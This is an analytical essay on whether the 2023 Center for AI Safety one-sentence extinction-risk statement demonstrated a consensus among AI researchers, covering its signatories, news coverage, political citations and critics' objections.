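# Did the 2023 Statement on AI Risk Show a Consensus Among AI Researchers?

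## What the 2023 statement said, who signed it and how it was reported

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence open letter about the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published it on 30 May 2023 with several hundred signatures. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list. They are two of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, also signed.

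OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months before the statement. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, collected more than 1,000 signatures for a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Few people at the leading AI companies signed that letter, but dozens signed the CAIS statement. News organisations in many countries reported the statement the day it was published.

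Some people have since cited the list of signatories as evidence of a consensus among AI researchers. A consensus here means that a large majority of a defined group agrees on a defined claim. A list of names can show this only if we know what the signatories agreed to and what fraction they make up of the group they are said to represent.

### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in two can sign it in good faith, as can someone who puts it at one in a hundred and considers that high. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted the day the statement was released that the signatories had also not specified what the dangers were, how to reduce them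 or who should do it.

The statement the signatories endorsed used the word "extinction", but reporters often wrote "existential risk" instead. That term is broader, because it also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, wanted the statement short. Roose reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that Hendrycks hoped to unite experts who disagree about which dangers matter most and what to do about them, and thought a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. This worked for gathering signatures, but it makes a consensus harder to infer from them, because more people will sign a statement that commits them to less, and their signatures then reveal less about what they think.

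In a short preamble, CAIS wrote that it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take them seriously. It probably meant that people who worried in private would see that others worried too, and would find it easier to speak. This is looser than the game theory sense of common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Hendrycks made a similar point to Roose, calling the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders and complaining of a misconception, common even inside the AI community, that there were only a "handful of doomers".

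CAIS set out to refute the idea that hardly anyone in the field was worried, and a few hundred verified signatures do refute it. But a growing number of worried experts can still be a minority, and the preamble contains no estimate of how many experts remained unconvinced.

### How the names got there

David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Cambridge, had the idea of using a single sentence instead of a longer letter. He told the Associated Press, in a story KSL ran as *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, that people used to mock his concern about existential risk from AI. Hendrycks said in the same story that researchers had been "silently speaking among each other" and needed a push to speak publicly.

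The first signatures came through personal networks. According to Roose, CAIS started with a few high-profile experts, including Hinton, and the text then reached several of the major AI labs, where some employees signed. CAIS also put a form on its website. In a 2024 version of the page, the form had fields for a name, a work email address, a title and an affiliation, and, under the heading "Relevant category", a box to tick beside the words "I am an AI scientist". People who filled it in then got an email asking them to confirm.

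The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisers verified signatories "through email confirmation or personal contact". That is a reasonable guard against forged names, and there is no good reason to doubt that nearly everyone listed signed.

The organisers published only the signatures of people they considered prominent enough, because they thought this would give the statement more authority. It is hard to tell from outside how prominent a signatory had to be. The list includes a former head of state and Turing Award winners, but also an assistant professor of health and exercise science, so a faculty job in any subject seems to have been enough in at least some cases.

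The list is therefore self-selected, meaning that the people on it chose to take part and may not resemble the group they come from. A survey of a profession starts with a sampling frame, a list of the people to invite, and afterwards reports the response rate, the share of them who answered. CAIS had neither and didn't need them for its purposes, but without them the list can't show what share of AI researchers agreed with the statement. For example, 160 signatures would represent 80% of the AI scientists who had seen the statement by the end of May if 200 had seen it, but less than 1% if 20,000 had. Nobody knows how many people read the statement and decided against signing, or how many others would have signed if a colleague had sent them the link.

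### Who was on the list

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) sorted its signatories under two labels, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Its page as archived on 31 May 2023, the day after publication, shows 376 names. The first label is on 161 of them (43 per cent) and the second on 214 (57 per cent), while one name has no label. The archived page ends in a "Show More" button, so the full list may have been longer.

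The 161 AI scientists are a strong group. They include Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook; Andrew Barto, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards); David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo; and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. A little over 100 give a post at a university or research academy. Almost a third, 52, give an affiliation with Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, sometimes next to a professorship, and 33 of those are with Google or Google DeepMind. The companies' large share fits with the way the statement spread through the labs. It is also a sign of self-selection, since these few companies surely don't employ a third of the world's AI researchers.

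The other label covers a much more varied group, including at least 20 philosophers, such as Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, and at least 17 physicists and astronomers. It also covers economists, lawyers, psychologists, a haematologist, a former president of Estonia, the climate writer Bill McKibben and the musician Grimes. Many of them know a lot about some other danger to humanity, such as pandemics or nuclear weapons, and CAIS may have wanted them for that reason. Their signatures are evidence of how concern had spread among educated people, but not direct evidence of what AI researchers thought.

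The labels are inexact in some cases. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, are "Other Notable Figures", while the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, count as AI scientists. A director of product management at Google DeepMind has the scientist's label, but a couple of computer science professors don't. Katja Grace, the lead researcher of AI Impacts, a group that runs large surveys of AI researchers, is also an "Other Notable Figure". If the box on the form decided these cases, the labels mostly reflect how people described themselves. Moving all the doubtful cases one way or the other would change the count somewhat, but it wouldn't make this a list of AI researchers.

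Some readers elsewhere had dismissed the statement as an attempt by AI companies to shape regulation in their own favour. Early in the discussion below *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that most signatories were academics. This is correct, since roughly 260 of the 376 people on the archived list are academics. However, about 155 of those academics are listed under "Other Notable Figures", so academics who study AI are a minority of the signatories.

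The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later added Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (a Turing Award winner whom it also listed under "Other Notable Figures") and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI. The 2024 version of its page lists more working AI researchers, including Nando de Freitas and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind and a research scientist at Meta AI. It also lists the philosopher Peter Singer, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, an Apollo astronaut, an actor and a former prime minister of Nepal. CAIS gave no running total beside the names, so the balance between the two labels after May 2023 is uncertain.

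### The press release and the headlines

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used bolder language in its press release than in its preamble to the statement. The headline began "Top AI Scientists Warn" and went on to claim that the risk of extinction from AI is "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed to a weaker claim, that reducing that risk should be a priority alongside reducing the risk of nuclear war. In the body of the release, CAIS described the signatories as a "historic coalition of AI experts", joined by philosophers, legal scholars, physicists and others, and wrote that this coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. A list of signatures can establish that the signatories hold this view, but not that it is correct.

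CAIS did not say that most AI scientists agreed with the statement, and it disclosed in its press release that leaders from Meta had not signed. It emphasized the signatories' eminence to reporters, including the two most cited computer scientists, the textbook authors and "three Turing Award winners". The third winner, after Hinton and Bengio, was Martin Hellman, a cryptographer whom CAIS did not label an AI scientist.

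Reporters described the signatories in different ways, and one group of headlines pointed to industry. The New York Times used "industry leaders", and The Spokesman-Review ran the Washington Post's story as *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say*. DW's headline used "top AI executives", though its first line described a more mixed "collection" of people. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) also fits this group, although its opening sentence switches to "experts". A reader of these headlines would think the warning came from companies and the people who run them. That description is narrower than the list of signatories, but in a way safer, because the chief executives of three leading labs had signed.

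Other outlets called the signatories "experts", including the BBC in *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, the Associated Press in its story on KSL, and Agence France-Presse in Boyle's *AI poses ‘extinction’ risk, say experts*. RTÉ's *Top AI CEOs, experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI*, which used Reuters copy, mentioned both CEOs and experts. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) began with "AI experts", gave no number, and said they were warning that AI could soon be smarter than people and that it was time to impose limits on it. Many signatories believed that, but it isn't in the sentence they signed.

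The phrase "experts warn" is accurate even if only two experts have given a warning, but many readers will take it to mean experts in general, as they do with "dentists recommend" in an advertisement. If the coverage gave people the impression of a consensus, a good part of that impression probably came from this wording, even if every headline was accurate.

Some reports also misstated how many people had signed or who they were. The BBC and Boyle wrote of "dozens" of supporters or specialists when hundreds had signed. Roose described the signatories as more than 350 "executives, researchers and engineers working in A.I.", and Allen's Daily Mail article, *A.I. ‘could wipe out humanity’*, referred to "more than 350 experts". Their totals were about right, but their errors matter more here because they counted the philosophers, the physicists and Grimes as people who work on AI. CAIS had listed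 the outside professions in its press release that same day. The Los Angeles Times was more accurate with "hundreds of AI-involved business leaders and academics", and the Associated Press was more accurate still with "hundreds of leading figures".

Several outlets reported that not everyone agreed. The BBC went furthest, writing in its fourth sentence, "But others say the fears are overblown", and later quoting critics by name and attributing similar doubts to "many other experts". Roose gave the sceptics a paragraph, and both he and DW mentioned that Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, had not signed. The Associated Press reported complaints that the makers of AI were hyping their own products. The Los Angeles Times called it "up for debate" whether the technology posed a major risk, and Popular Science ran the headline "Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be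 more of the same hype".

None of these twelve outlets wrote in its headline or opening lines that AI researchers as a whole agreed with the statement. The closest was probably Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, for the Australian broadcaster ABC, who wrote that "the world's biggest creators of artificial intelligence are screaming in unison". Even the companies were not in unison, since Meta was absent. Vincent quoted no critic, but he did quote Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture and a signatory, who took the statement to show "it is commonly accepted that the threats from AI are real". The Washington Post's reporters came near to a claim about the field when they wrote that most of its "most influential leaders" had stayed away from the March letter but signed this one. Influential leaders are a small and unusual part of a research field, and the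 story on The Spokesman-Review's site went on to note that the chief executives of Google and Microsoft were missing.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of how the press covered the statement. A dozen English-language stories are enough to show the range of wordings readers saw in the first days, but not how common each wording was or how readers understood it.

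## The case that the signatories speak for the field

Some people have gone further than the first news stories and cited the list as evidence of a consensus among AI researchers. Others have cited it only to show that worry about extinction is not a fringe view in the field. A consensus requires a large majority of AI researchers, but a view is not fringe if a fair number of them hold it and some of those are well respected by their colleagues, even if most of the field disagrees.

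### Who has claimed a consensus

Outright claims of consensus are hard to find. The clearest is in *CAIS Statement on AI Existential Risk*, an entry in an online database about AI governance, last updated in May 2025. It says that the list of signatories represents "a remarkable consensus among the people who understand the technology best", and that the signatories are "the people building these systems", not outsiders. That last description fits Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, but not the philosophers and physicists on the list.

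The author also didn't define the group that is supposed to agree. If "the people who understand the technology best" means the signatories, the claim is true by definition. If it means AI researchers in general, the author needed to know what those who hadn't signed thought, and the entry contains nothing about them.

In an online discussion soon after the statement came out, a commenter complained that the German news magazine Der Spiegel had made expert opinion look completely unclear when, in the commenter's view, it was close to a consensus. Der Spiegel had reported disagreement in the research community and given Yann LeCun as its example. The complaint has some merit, because readers can infer very little about the number of sceptics from one name. But they can't infer it from the names of several hundred supporters either, and Der Spiegel was right that researchers disagreed.

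### Speeches and campaigns

Politicians began citing the warning within two weeks. In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that "scientists and experts" saw AI as a danger to humanity's existence, "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He didn't name the CAIS statement, but Massoud (2023) connected his remark to it in *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'*. If Guterres meant the statement, he overstated it, since the signatories had compared the priority of the two dangers, not their size.

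European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2023) was more careful. In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, delivered that September, she read out the whole statement and attributed it to hundreds of "leading AI developers, academics and experts". She mentioned no dissent, but made no claim about what the rest of the field believed.

Six weeks later, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), credited the statement to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". He also said that there was "a real debate" and that some experts thought the danger would never arise. In the same speech he proposed an expert panel on AI, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which he said was set up "to reach an international scientific consensus". He would be unlikely to propose such a panel if he thought the signatures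 already showed a consensus.

The campaign group ControlAI has probably made the most systematic political use of the sentence. It wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, and asks British politicians to sign a short text. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens with the claim that "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies" have called mitigating the risk of extinction a global priority. This is accurate (Hinton and Hassabis both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, after signing), but it doesn't show whether the AI scientists are a dozen people or most of the profession.

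*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's text by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The post, co-written by lgonza, comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI. About half of the politicians who had not already supported the cause signed after a meeting. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in July that Luciana Berger, a former MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading the campaign. The signatures are good evidence that the CAIS sentence persuades politicians, but they add nothing to what we know about AI researchers, because the politicians were relying on the CAIS list of signatories.

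ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany is worded more strongly. It says the same kinds of people have warned that "AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". This is close to the headline of the CAIS press release, but nobody signed that wording.

ControlAI also helped several peers prepare for two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record, has the speeches of 8 January. Lord Fairfax quoted the first half of the statement, without the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war, and added that he thought extinction from AI should be *the* global priority. Lord Goldsmith told the committee that "hundreds of AI experts" had "recently" signed, though the statement was then two and a half years old. The list archived in May 2023 had 161 AI scientists, so "hundreds" was an exaggeration at first, though later additions may have made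 it true. Baroness Ritchie took the signatures of three chief executives to mean that AI companies "appear to agree with the scale of the risk", although the statement gives no scale.

Peers also heard that experts disagree. Baroness Bennett said in the same debate that many experts see a great deal of hype around human-level AI. Three weeks later, in a debate on 29 January, Lord Tarassenko described "a wide variety of views among AI experts" about how soon superintelligence might arrive (Hansard, 2026). Its timing is a separate question from whether extinction deserves priority, but his remark is a reminder that the experts whom politicians cite don't all agree.

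None of these politicians called the list a consensus, and their arguments don't depend on one. Sunak argued that leaders should take the risk seriously even if it was unlikely, because the consequences would be so bad and so many of the technology's developers were worried. Someone who would act on a one-in-fifty chance of disaster only needs to know that serious people think the chance is real. Lord Clement-Jones went further and backed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on how to build it safely, which makes disagreement among experts a reason to wait.

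### The most cited names

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) most prominently emphasized the signatories' eminence. It listed the two most cited computer scientists, the textbook authors, Dawn Song, the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy, and scientists behind "every version of GPT". Campaigners still argue this way. A 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, cited the warnings of "Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton" and of Bengio, "the most-cited computer scientist of all time".

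Hinton and Bengio are among the people who invented the methods AI systems use. If people worried about extinction from AI only because they didn't know how the systems work and got their ideas from films, we wouldn't expect these two to share the worry. They also had little to gain from telling the public that their life's work might end in catastrophe. Their signatures are therefore strong evidence that a well-informed researcher can hold this view, and a view with such supporters isn't a fringe one.

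The signatories' prominence doesn't show that most researchers share their view. Citation counts measure how much others have used a researcher's papers, and someone can use Hinton's methods every day without agreeing with him about extinction. CAIS could also choose the categories in which its signatories came first. A critic could list distinctions held by non-signatories, such as LeCun's Turing Award.

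Hinton is a good example of how far an eminent researcher can move from the prevailing view. In a June 2023 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety quoted him recalling that a few people had believed AI could become smarter than people, but "most people thought it was way off". He had thought so too, putting it 30 to 50 years away or more, before he changed his mind. His change of mind is a reason to look at the arguments that persuaded him, but it doesn't show how many of his colleagues changed theirs.

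### Rival companies and two dozen countries

Leaders of competing companies signed the statement, which makes it harder to attribute to one company's marketing or internal culture than if only OpenAI's staff had signed. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who compete for the same customers and researchers, all signed. The Spokesman-Review reported that Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer, did too.

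The Center for AI Safety also counted signatories from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Brazil and Japan, and linked to an explanation by a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences of why he signed. Hendrycks told the Associated Press that the concerned people came "from all top universities". AI researchers in Beijing and San Francisco have different employers and governments, and probably different worries about their careers, so a single local cause is a poor explanation for why they endorsed the same sentence.

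But a consensus depends on the proportion of researchers who agree, and the range of countries and companies represented doesn't show that. CAIS counted a country if even one person from it signed, so two dozen countries could mean two dozen people outside the United States, or two hundred. Similarly, two senior people at Microsoft signed and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not, but those three decisions don't show what the company's researchers thought.

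The signatories were also less independent than their affiliations suggest. The text spread through personal networks, so some people probably signed because a colleague they admired had. The range of affiliations is still good evidence that the worry isn't limited to one company or clique, but it is weak evidence of a consensus.

### Private concern

The list may understate support for the statement because some people who agreed with it kept quiet. The Center for AI Safety wrote above the statement that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. Hendrycks told Roose that "many people privately would express concerns about these things". If he was right, a public list would miss some of the worried researchers.

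There is some evidence that speaking out had professional consequences. Hinton left Google in the same month as the statement to talk more freely about the dangers. In June 2024 the New York Post (2024) reported on an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns, and to support anonymous reporting of those concerns. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Its request for protection suggests that its supporters thought retaliation was possible.

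In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, quoted him as saying that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), Coxon said that researchers at both companies were more worried in private than their cautious public statements suggested.

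Coxon and Hubinger know their colleagues far better than an outsider does, but they are describing one or two companies in 2026. Anthropic especially attracts people who already worry about AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024. These view counts don't measure how many AI researchers agreed with the posts.

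Hubinger's reply also complicates the argument. He gave a frightening number under his own name while working for Anthropic, which suggests that researchers there, at least, could by then say such things openly. The pressure may have moved elsewhere. According to the RUSI commentary, chief executives now "prefer to cloud the issue" in the hope of avoiding regulation.

Suppose fear of speaking out kept nine in ten worried researchers off the list in 2023. The 161 AI scientists who signed would then represent about 1,600 worried researchers, which is 80% of a field of 2,000 people but only 8% of a field of 20,000. So even if the list is an undercount, worried researchers could still have been a minority. Nobody has measured how many of them fear kept from signing.

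Some researchers may also have felt pressure to sign. At a lab whose chief executive had signed, an employee may have found it easier to sign than to object, while at Meta it may have been easier to object. An anonymous survey would avoid most of this pressure, because respondents wouldn't have to worry about what their boss or colleagues think. Until we have such answers, private concern is a reason to suspect that the worried group is larger than it looks, which supports the claim that it isn't a fringe but doesn't show that the list represents a consensus.

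### What a short sentence can show

Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's much longer March letter and rejected the pause it called for, according to the Associated Press story on PBS. Some leaders of the same companies then signed the CAIS sentence. The easiest explanation is that they objected to the pause, not to the idea that AI might be extremely dangerous, and that their agreement on the danger became visible only when they could sign a statement that didn't call for a pause.

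A defender of the consensus reading can argue that people can really agree on one claim while disagreeing about nearly everything around it. Doctors who argue about the best treatment for a disease may all agree that it is serious. Similarly, someone who fears that AI will escape human control and someone who fears that terrorists will use it to make a virus can both sincerely want the risk of extinction to be a global priority. If AI researchers agree on anything in this area, it is more likely to be a modest claim like the statement's than a forecast or a policy.

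The sentence drew this wider support because its claim is modest, so the signatures show agreement only with that claim and can't be counted as support for a bolder one. Guterres came close to counting them that way, if he had the statement in mind, and so did Baroness Ritchie when she inferred agreement about the scale of the risk.

The statement's brevity also makes a refusal to sign more informative. A researcher might decline to sign a long letter because of one bad paragraph, but someone who reads a 22-word statement and declines probably disagrees with its main idea or doesn't want to be associated with the other signatories. A count of such refusals would be very useful for judging whether there was a consensus, but CAIS published only the names of people who signed.

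## The case that the signatories do not speak for the field

Several prominent researchers publicly rejected the statement or its framing. They are too few to show that most of the field did the same, but some also made claims about what most AI researchers think.

### Researchers who objected

Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, whom Bengio once supervised, did early work on machine translation that helped lead to the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. When VentureBeat asked him about the statement, Cho said there were "just too many letters" and that he generally never signed petitions. He said that a rogue AI could of course be dangerous, as nuclear weapons and climate change could, but complained that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". He had read the transcript of a recent Senate hearing on AI and was disappointed that Altman gave no proposal for regulating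 military uses of the technology, and that nobody discussed how it could improve healthcare. Cho might therefore have accepted the statement on a literal reading without signing it.

Cho also objected to the "hero scientist" narrative. He said that letters like this one always put Hinton and Bengio at the top, although machine learning is the work of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands. He respected both men, but thought that anyone's view of how likely and how bad a future event would be is partly subjective. This is a good objection to inferring a consensus from famous names. However, Cho had no figures either when he agreed with another researcher that the people who talk most about existential risk are "a fringe group" within machine learning.

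Yann LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023) in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he argued that being intelligent doesn't make anyone want to take over. He said humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, while orangutans are smart and have no such desire. He also expected engineers to make advanced AI safe gradually, as they did with airliners, by building in guardrails it can't break.

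In May 2023 LeCun tweeted that AI researchers' most common reaction to prophecies of doom was "face palming", and the BBC quoted him in its story on the statement. He cited no survey. He knew many researchers, so his impression deserves some weight, but he had recently misjudged two he knew especially well. In a Facebook discussion that spring, he had said that neither Bengio nor Hinton thought AI had any significant probability of killing everyone, but weeks later the two headed the CAIS list.

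In October 2023 LeCun asked experts who didn't believe in extinction threats to speak up, according to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*. Hendrycks had said much the same about researchers who were privately worried. Both may have been right that some colleagues were keeping quiet, but neither could say how many.

LeCun has since left Meta, and his view hasn't changed. In May 2026 he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" and wrong, as reported in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

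Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who co-founded the research team Google Brain, was more tentative at first. A week after the statement, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023) that he really respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk" of extinction. He promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who might explain it. He also relayed computer scientist Chris Manning's claim that the AI community has a "large, quiet majority" who build useful software and don't share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd". If Manning was right, the signatories were a minority, but Ng cited no survey or count to support the claim.

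By October, Ng was much less tentative. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported that he called the extinction scenario a "bad idea" and feared it would lead to a second bad idea, a licensing system for AI that would "crush innovation".

Some researchers worried a great deal about AI but not about extinction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had signed the March letter calling for a pause, but he told Agence France-Presse that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete enough (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). A researcher's alarm about AI in general therefore doesn't reliably show whether they agree with the CAIS statement.

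### What Hinton and Ng agreed on

Hinton was one of the people Ng talked to, and in June 2023 they published a conversation in which both said AI researchers needed to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had on global warming. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, Hinton thought opinions in the field differed significantly and that there were even conflicting factions. He worried that policymakers, who rely on researchers for technical advice, could cherry-pick whichever opinion suited them. He hoped researchers could at least agree on some of the major threats and how urgent they were.

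Hinton and Ng agreed that AI researchers had no consensus on the risk. Neither had polled the field, but they knew it well and disagreed about the risk itself, which makes their agreement fairly convincing. Hinton's name was first on the CAIS list and he wanted governments to act, so he would have had every reason to mention it if he had thought that most of his colleagues agreed with him.

They also discussed whether chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), understand what they write or only reproduce statistical patterns. Hinton believed chatbots do understand, and expected that settling this question would bring researchers closer together on the risks. LeCun explained his own disagreement with Hinton in a similar way, telling TIME that Hinton "believes LLMs are smarter than I believe they are". So researchers disagree about extinction partly because they disagree about what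 today's systems can do.

Some of the people most worried about extinction also accept that experts are divided. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and claiming a consensus would help their case. Yet a page on the book's website, *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, names LeCun and Ng as scientists with the opposite view and describes the lack of consensus as a sign of an immature field.

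### 160 names in a field of thousands

A critic might use the numbers to argue that the signatories were a tiny minority. For a 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted roughly 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The archived list has 161 AI scientists, equivalent to 0.8% of that group. For a later survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified 165,226 people who had written AI-related papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. The 161 scientists are equivalent to 0.1% of that larger group.

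Both percentages are rough. The larger group includes scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. Some of the 161 may belong to neither group, since CAIS labeled at least one product director a scientist. The main problem, which better figures wouldn't fix, is that most people who agree with a statement never sign it.

The number of names on a list is the number of supporters multiplied by the share of them who end up on it. CAIS published the result of that multiplication, and we know neither of the numbers that went into it. In a field of 20,000 researchers, all of these combinations produce 160 names:

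| Researchers who agree | Share of the field | Share of supporters on the list | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 16% | 160 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 4% | 160 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1.6% | 160 |
| 16,000 | 80% | 1% | 160 |

A small minority supports the statement in the first row, and a large majority supports it in the last. If someone finds the four signing rates equally plausible, seeing the list should not change how plausible they find each of the four levels of support.

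A signing rate of 1% could be realistic, because supporters appeared on the list only if they heard about the statement in time, decided to sign it and were prominent enough for CAIS to publish their names. If 10% of supporters heard about it, 20% of those signed and CAIS published 50% of the signatures, 1% of supporters would be on the list. If the shares were 40%, 50% and 80% instead, the rate would be 16%.

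Nobody has measured what share of the statement's supporters appear on the list, and there are reasons to suspect both a high share and a low one. The text spread through personal networks, which probably reached worried researchers first and so raised the share of supporters who heard about it. But a commenter in an online discussion complained that CAIS had stopped publishing new signatures at least a day before the announcement, so even famous people who signed late were missing from the list.

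At least 160 or so AI scientists signed the statement, and later signatures raised this number. Yudkowsky and Soares's website says that more than 300 AI scientists signed, which would be 1.5% of 20,000. The share of the field that agrees with the statement could still be anything from a small minority to nearly everyone.

We have no similar minimum for the number of opponents, because CAIS gave people no way to sign against the statement. When VentureBeat asked Cho whether he would write a letter of his own, he said it would be ridiculous to declare that there's "absolutely no way" a rogue AI will turn everyone into paperclips. Many sceptics are probably in his position. They think the risk is small, remote or a distraction, and it's hard to write a rousing sentence about that. A counter-letter with 500 names would only have given us a second minimum, because we wouldn't know what share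 of opponents had signed it.

### What the signatories meant

What the signatures show depends on what the signatories thought they were signing. Two days after the statement came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier explained his signature in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He was surprised by headlines saying that AI could lead to extinction. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction", he wrote. He thought AI posed a risk similar to those of pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had understood the statement to mean that.

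Schneier had focused on the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He put the three dangers "in the same bucket" and thought that asking for as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction", and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. He has explicitly denied that he fears extinction from AI, so it is wrong to count him among the experts who do.

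Schneier also quoted and agreed with three critics of the statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought that most signatories believed runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would require a major scientific advance. If they were right, many signatories could have put AI's present harms first, as the critics wanted, without contradicting themselves. But the critics were guessing what several hundred people believed, as LeCun was guessing what the field believed.

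Other signatories meant something far stronger than Schneier did. Yudkowsky told Fast Company, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, that the sentence sounds true both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who thinks AI will kill everyone by default. He called it "a tent large enough to include me". If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Hinton as saying in 2024 that he thought the existential risk was "more than 50 percent". He has also estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. Both figures can be right, since only the second has a time limit, but reporters who quote one without its wording can make him seem much more or less worried.

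One signatory puts the risk above one half, while another, Schneier, doesn't think it exists. Schneier is probably unusual, since few signatories would have missed the word "extinction" in a 22-word sentence. Most presumably thought the risk was real, but it is much less certain how large they thought it was.

### The charge of self-interest

Many critics focused on the company leaders who signed. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* that the statement let companies like OpenAI draw public attention away from the legality of their systems and the false information those systems produce. In the same article, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the statement a "media stunt". She thought it made the companies' technology look more powerful than it was and distracted people from harms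 such as surveillance and exploitative labour.

Ng suspected a different motive. He told an Australian newspaper that some large tech companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Strict licensing would hurt small competitors most. LeCun was still making a broader version of the charge in 2026, when he said that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell." Fortune (2026) quoted him in a story mainly about warnings of job losses.

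Some evidence supports the charge. Shortly before he signed, Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing system, and he had threatened to withdraw OpenAI's services from the European Union if it overregulated AI. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, told Fast Company that the executives already had the power to stop. "We'll know it isn't just theater when they quit their jobs," she said. But someone can profit from a belief and still hold it sincerely, so Altman's lobbying doesn't show whether he was sincere.

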